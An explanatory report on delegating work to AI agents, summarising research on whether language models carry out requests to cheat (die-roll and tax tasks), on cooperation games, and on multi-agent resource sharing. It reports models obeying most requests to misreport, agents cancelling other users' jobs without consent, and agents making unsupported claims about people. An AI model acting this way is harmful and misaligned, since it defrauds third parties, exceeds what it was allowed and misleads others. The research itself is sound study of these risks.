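| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
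| Goal dial | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people decide whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method they were offered, and they were about as honest as the people in the first study who had to delegate.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how easily people can avoid spelling out what they want. To cheat with explicit rules, someone has to enter an instruction like "if the roll is 1, report 6". With the dial, they can choose profit and let the program work out the rest. Similarly, Dana might never tell an agent to "claim €40 for the €25 dinner", but she might tell it to get her back as much as possible on her expenses.

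The 15% figure probably makes the dial look worse than it was. Only people who set it fully to accuracy counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have had a one-in-seven chance (14%) of counting as honest. This makes the percentages for the different methods hard to compare directly. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers instead, so the scoring doesn't explain the whole effect.

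People who wrote explicit rules were less honest than people who reported the rolls themselves, which the researchers had not expected. Vagueness therefore doesn't explain the whole effect either. Perhaps writing one dishonest rule is easier than telling one lie after another.

### Does the agent obey?

People can also tell an AI agent what they want in ordinary language, as they would a human assistant. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both kinds of helper. By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate with explicit rules. There was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people.

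Human agents, however, were much less likely than language models to carry out requests for full cheating. The experimenters recruited 975 people to act as agents and paid them to follow the instructions. These people carried out only about 25% to 40% of such requests in the die-roll task and a later one about taxes. In the die-roll task, three language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) carried out 98%, and a fourth, Llama 3.3, carried out 79%. The gap remained when the experimenters swapped the instructions meant for people and machines, so the wording doesn't explain it.

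In the tax task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35% of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. The models obeyed about 60% of requests to declare nothing. That rate is much lower than in the die-roll task, possibly because tax evasion is a familiar kind of wrongdoing, but still well above the rate for people.

The researchers also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well than a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever warning it received. The three newer models mostly kept cheating in the die-roll task unless the user's message ended with the ban. This remedy is awkward for a company because each kind of task would need its own ban.

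All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so we can't infer from the 98% how often an agent from late 2026 would obey. But the comparison with GPT-4 shows that a newer model isn't necessarily easier to keep honest.

If models continue to comply with requests to cheat more often than people do, delegation could increase cheating even if people become no less honest. Suppose 100 employees each ask an assistant to cheat as much as possible. At the rates in these experiments, human assistants would comply with 25 to 40 of the requests, and the models with 60 to 95. Cheap agents would also lead people to delegate more often. But instructions to a machine may leave more evidence than a private conversation with a human assistant.

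Competition between agents could make dishonesty more common. In another study, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports, and they preferred dishonest ones. They were also more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A vendor whose expenses agent refused to inflate claims might lose customers to one whose agent was willing to.

After trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, though, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves next time. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people do tasks themselves by default, which seems practical for a short expenses form but less so for a job that takes all afternoon.

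### When delegation helped people cooperate

Fernández Domingos and colleagues found a more encouraging effect in their six-player game, where players will probably lose everything they have left if the group's payments into a common pot fall short of a target. In two versions, agents made the payments for the participants, who either chose one of five ready-made agents or set the rules for one, then had to let it play all ten rounds. Of the groups that used agents, 20 out of 23 reached the target, compared with 8 of the 12 groups in which people played for themselves.

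These numbers are small enough that, if delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still turn up about one time in six. Payoffs also varied more between players when agents played, so the higher success rate may have come with more inequality.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment. Someone who decides round by round may be tempted to hold back, or may angrily stop paying when another player contributes nothing. An agent follows the rule its owner chose beforehand. Of the agents that participants set up themselves, 41% compensated for others, typically by paying when the rest of the group had paid too little. Only about 8% never paid.

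Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe research by de Melo in which people behaved more fairly when they acted through a program. People also behaved more fairly when they wrote down in advance what they would do in each situation, without being told that they were programming anything. The effect therefore seems to come from planning ahead rather than from using a machine.

The form of delegation can therefore help explain both results. With the goal dial, people could benefit from cheating without describing it, while in the game they had to choose a specific way of playing and stick to it. But people who wrote explicit rules for the die rolls also had to commit to them, and they were still less honest than people who reported their own rolls.

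The rewards also differed. Inflating a die roll always earns more, whereas a player who contributes nothing in the game can lose everything. Planning ahead may help someone see that risk, but it gives someone who can safely inflate a roll no reason to be honest. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also cite experiments on negotiation and trading in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are in person.

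An experimenter could separate these explanations by adding a dial to the group game that runs from "protect the group" to "maximise my money". If people with the dial contributed less than people who wrote explicit rules, vagueness would be harmful even where cooperation is in everyone's interest. If they contributed the same, the rewards would probably matter more than vagueness.

### Groups of people and agents

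When people and agents played the group game together, they reached the target about as often as people playing alone. An older experiment compared all three kinds of group. *Construction and Evaluation of Social Agents in Hybrid Settings* (Meister, Schröter and colleagues, 2007) describes the INKA project in Berlin, in which people and software agents negotiated over swapping hospital shifts.

The agents had roles based on studies of real workplaces. The "family type", for example, preferred early and night shifts and cared about money, while the "team type" compromised readily. Human participants played the same roles through a screen that hid whether they were dealing with a person or a program. The researchers scored each group from 0 to 10. How fully people and agents got the free time they wanted made up 80% of the score, and how few negotiations failed made up the other 20%.

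All-human groups scored 8.37 on average, mixed groups 7.94 and all-agent groups 6.59. Meister and colleagues had expected mixed groups to do best. They think people did well by interpreting their roles flexibly, waiting for good offers and learning how others reacted, none of which the agents could do. The experimenters had also slowed the agents so that participants wouldn't recognise them, which removed one of the agents' main advantages.

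Groups with varied roles scored higher than groups in which everyone had the same role (7.81 compared with 5.97). Among groups with all six roles, mixed groups of people and agents scored almost the same as all-human groups (8.27 and 8.20). The overall lead of the all-human groups may therefore come partly from the roles they happened to play, since there were few all-human runs and they used roles that turned out to be good at negotiating. Scores also varied between runs of the same setup, so the experiment gives clearer evidence that varied roles help than that either all-human or mixed groups do better.

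AI agents that use the same language model may act alike. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports an experiment in which drivers received a shared forecast about what other drivers would do. Agents kept avoiding the less crowded road, even though they lost time by doing so. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged under 60 minutes, but no agent did. The researchers think agents with the same model reason alike, so one forecast can lead many of them to the same choice even if their past experiences differ.

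Mixed groups of people and agents had lower total costs than groups of agents alone. But when agents made up a large share of a mixed group, the agents had higher costs than the people. The group average would not show this difference, which matters to anyone whose agent is on the crowded road.

### One agent each, or one for everyone?

Suppose thirty people from Dana's company are going to the trade fair, and the company has reserved twelve rooms near the hall. Each traveller could send their own agent to book a room, or a single agent could collect all thirty requests and assign the rooms. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these arrangements in 77 simulated scenarios, using recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

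In each scenario, several users wanted more from a limited resource than it could provide. The separate agents each worked for one user and could usually message each other. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the shared agent produced better results for the group than the separate agents did in every setting.

| What users shared | Measure of success | Separate agents | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|
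| An overnight computing budget | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for software changes before a release | Value of changes made in time, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| A fully booked clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The shared agent honoured this request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

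The separate agents failed for different reasons in different settings. Many did nothing when they had to share the computing budget with a large group. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

Other agents, those using OpenAI's and Alibaba's models, were too active. On average, they cancelled or shrank other users' jobs about four to seven times per run without those users' consent. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher, because the score counted only the value of completed work. A company that judged its agents by total output might therefore reward them for sabotaging colleagues' work.

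In the group orders, timing caused many of the failures. Another user's agent nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent received it before committing to the order in only 47% to 67% of runs. But more messages did not always help. In the clinic, Claude Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message each other directly and relied on the shared calendar and patient notes (81% compared with 70% in matched runs).

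Claude Opus 5 agents also made at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58% of the group-order runs. This suggests that they can give other agents false information without being asked. The runs did not test whether newer models obey requests to cheat, because nobody had told the agents to mislead anyone. The researchers used Claude Opus 5 itself to identify the unsupported claims and did not compare its judgements with people's.

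The comparison favours the shared agent in some ways. That agent received every user's request directly, which might be impossible if the users worked for competing companies. The researchers measured success for the group or for one chosen user, so their results don't show that everyone would be better off with a shared agent. Dana might reasonably want her own agent if a shared one gave the best rooms to her colleagues. The users were also simulated, so no one could step in when an agent stalled, as a traveller without a hotel probably would.

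### Modelling people and agents together

In *Autonomous Technology as a Challenge to the Sociological Theory of Action* (2011), Johannes Weyer and Robin Fink tried to build a general model of systems in which people and machines both make decisions. They started from the sociologist Hartmut Esser's model for explaining social outcomes, in which a situation shapes how people see their options, each person makes a choice, and their choices together produce a new situation. Weyer and Fink extended this to machines, because a machine's action can also change the situation for everyone else.

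In an experiment testing the model, people driving with a simulated assistance system tended to hold the system responsible for goals that were partly their own. If thirty travellers each assume that their agent is watching the company's travel budget, perhaps nobody is watching it. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment did not test what happens when many users and agents affect one another.

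Computer simulations can explore such larger systems by giving simulated people rules for making choices. In one simulation, central control mostly performed better than decentralised coordination, which surprised the researchers, but the result depended on the mix of simulated people. In another, which modelled city traffic, soft control seemed to work best. Soft control influences people's choices without dictating them. Simulated people can make only the choices their designers gave them, so these results are more useful for finding possible problems than for predicting how real people would react.

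### Weyer's double trap

Weyer and Reineke describe a dilemma they call a "double trap". If agents organise themselves, they may produce results that nobody wanted and nobody can stop. If a central system controls them to prevent this, it may take away people's freedom to act and to learn from their mistakes.

Road traffic shows how the first danger could arise. A navigation system that finds a way round a jam helps its driver, but if thousands of drivers take the same detour, they fill residential streets. Each system may have worked as intended, so there may be no faulty one to switch off. Someone would have to notice the combined effect and be able to change all the routes.

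A central system could assign every driver a route and enforce it. Weyer and Reineke worry that people would then stop learning how their surroundings work. In their example, the electronic speed limit outside a nursery is 40 km/h one day and 30 the next, and the driver never finds out why. A pizza advertisement appears one evening but not the next. People learn by making a plan, seeing it fail and adjusting it, which is difficult if a system keeps changing the conditions or prevents the failure.

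They also mention a pricing system that the German railway introduced in December 2002. By their account, its fares changed every few hours. Passengers could no longer tell what a trip would cost, and many stopped taking the train. The railway withdrew the system in July 2003. This supports their point about learning, but it also shows that people can resist a confusing system if they have an alternative. Dana could drive to a meeting, but she may not be able to refuse the agent her employer requires.

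Weyer and Reineke rely mainly on Gene Rochlin's 1998 book *Trapped in the Net* when they discuss the danger of central control. Rochlin studied computers in offices, financial trading, the armed forces and organisations that must operate very reliably. In his account, mainframe computers supported central planning in the 1950s and 1960s, and personal computers then gave individuals and departments more independence. From the 1990s, networks connected those computers, so managers could collect information from every part of an organisation and intervene directly at any level.

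Rochlin called this "micro-management". He argued that it removes slack, the spare time and discretion people need to deal with surprises. He blamed the constant pursuit of efficiency and did not think computers made this inevitable. The British coal board fits that view, since it was trying to tighten managerial control over miners in the 1950s, long before computer networks existed.

His cases make the danger plausible, especially because a company's agents could record far more about its staff than a 1990s network did. A manager might see every hotel Dana considered and how long she took to choose. But case studies can't show how often networks lead to this kind of control. How managers use the information also matters. They could use the same records to find out why an agent keeps booking the wrong week or to question Dana about every hotel she rejected.

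### Is there a third option?

Weyer and Reineke saw other possible futures besides these two dangers. For air traffic they listed four: keeping the existing controllers, letting aircraft coordinate themselves, controlling pilotless aircraft from one centre, and involving operators in designing the system while organisations build a shared safety culture. The last is an alternative to both extremes. They also cited companies that had successfully combined central direction with independent teams, but doubted that this would transfer easily to people and machines, because those teams had relied on meeting face to face.

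The rule that pilots must obey TCAS combines the two in another way, because the aircraft coordinate with each other but every crew follows the same rule. Some of the remedies that Paliskara and colleagues tested work similarly. In the software queue, each user kept a separate agent, but all the agents learned the release manager's priority order. With a lead agent that also announced which change to drop, they reached 97% of the best possible result, compared with 92% for the single shared Claude Opus 5 agent. Claude Opus 5 agents did about as well without the lead if they knew the priority order.

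In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised success from 71% to 95%. For group orders, the researchers reran failed cases with a system that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Claude Opus 5 agents then honoured the special request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% in reruns without that block.

These remedies show that designers can improve coordination without replacing everyone's agent with one controller. A shared agent might also have done better with clearer instructions, so the remedies don't establish that separate agents are better. They were also specific to each setting. Letting only a lead agent place the group order, for instance, made almost no difference.

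A shared rule also leaves open the question of power, because somebody has to decide the priorities. A company can do this for its own hotel rooms. When agents from a hundred companies compete for rooms on a public website, there may be no one with the authority to set a rule for all of them, or each company may want a rule that favours its own staff. The first danger therefore remains largely unsolved outside organisations, unless the website or a regulator sets the terms.

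How much people can still learn depends on what the rule covers and whether they can see it. For the trade fair, Dana's company could give the first rooms to the people setting up the stand and assign the rest in order of request. Each traveller's agent would still choose the flights, and colleagues could swap rooms. If someone with a bad back ended up in a hotel forty minutes away, they could see which rule the company had applied, find a colleague willing to swap and argue for a different rule next year.
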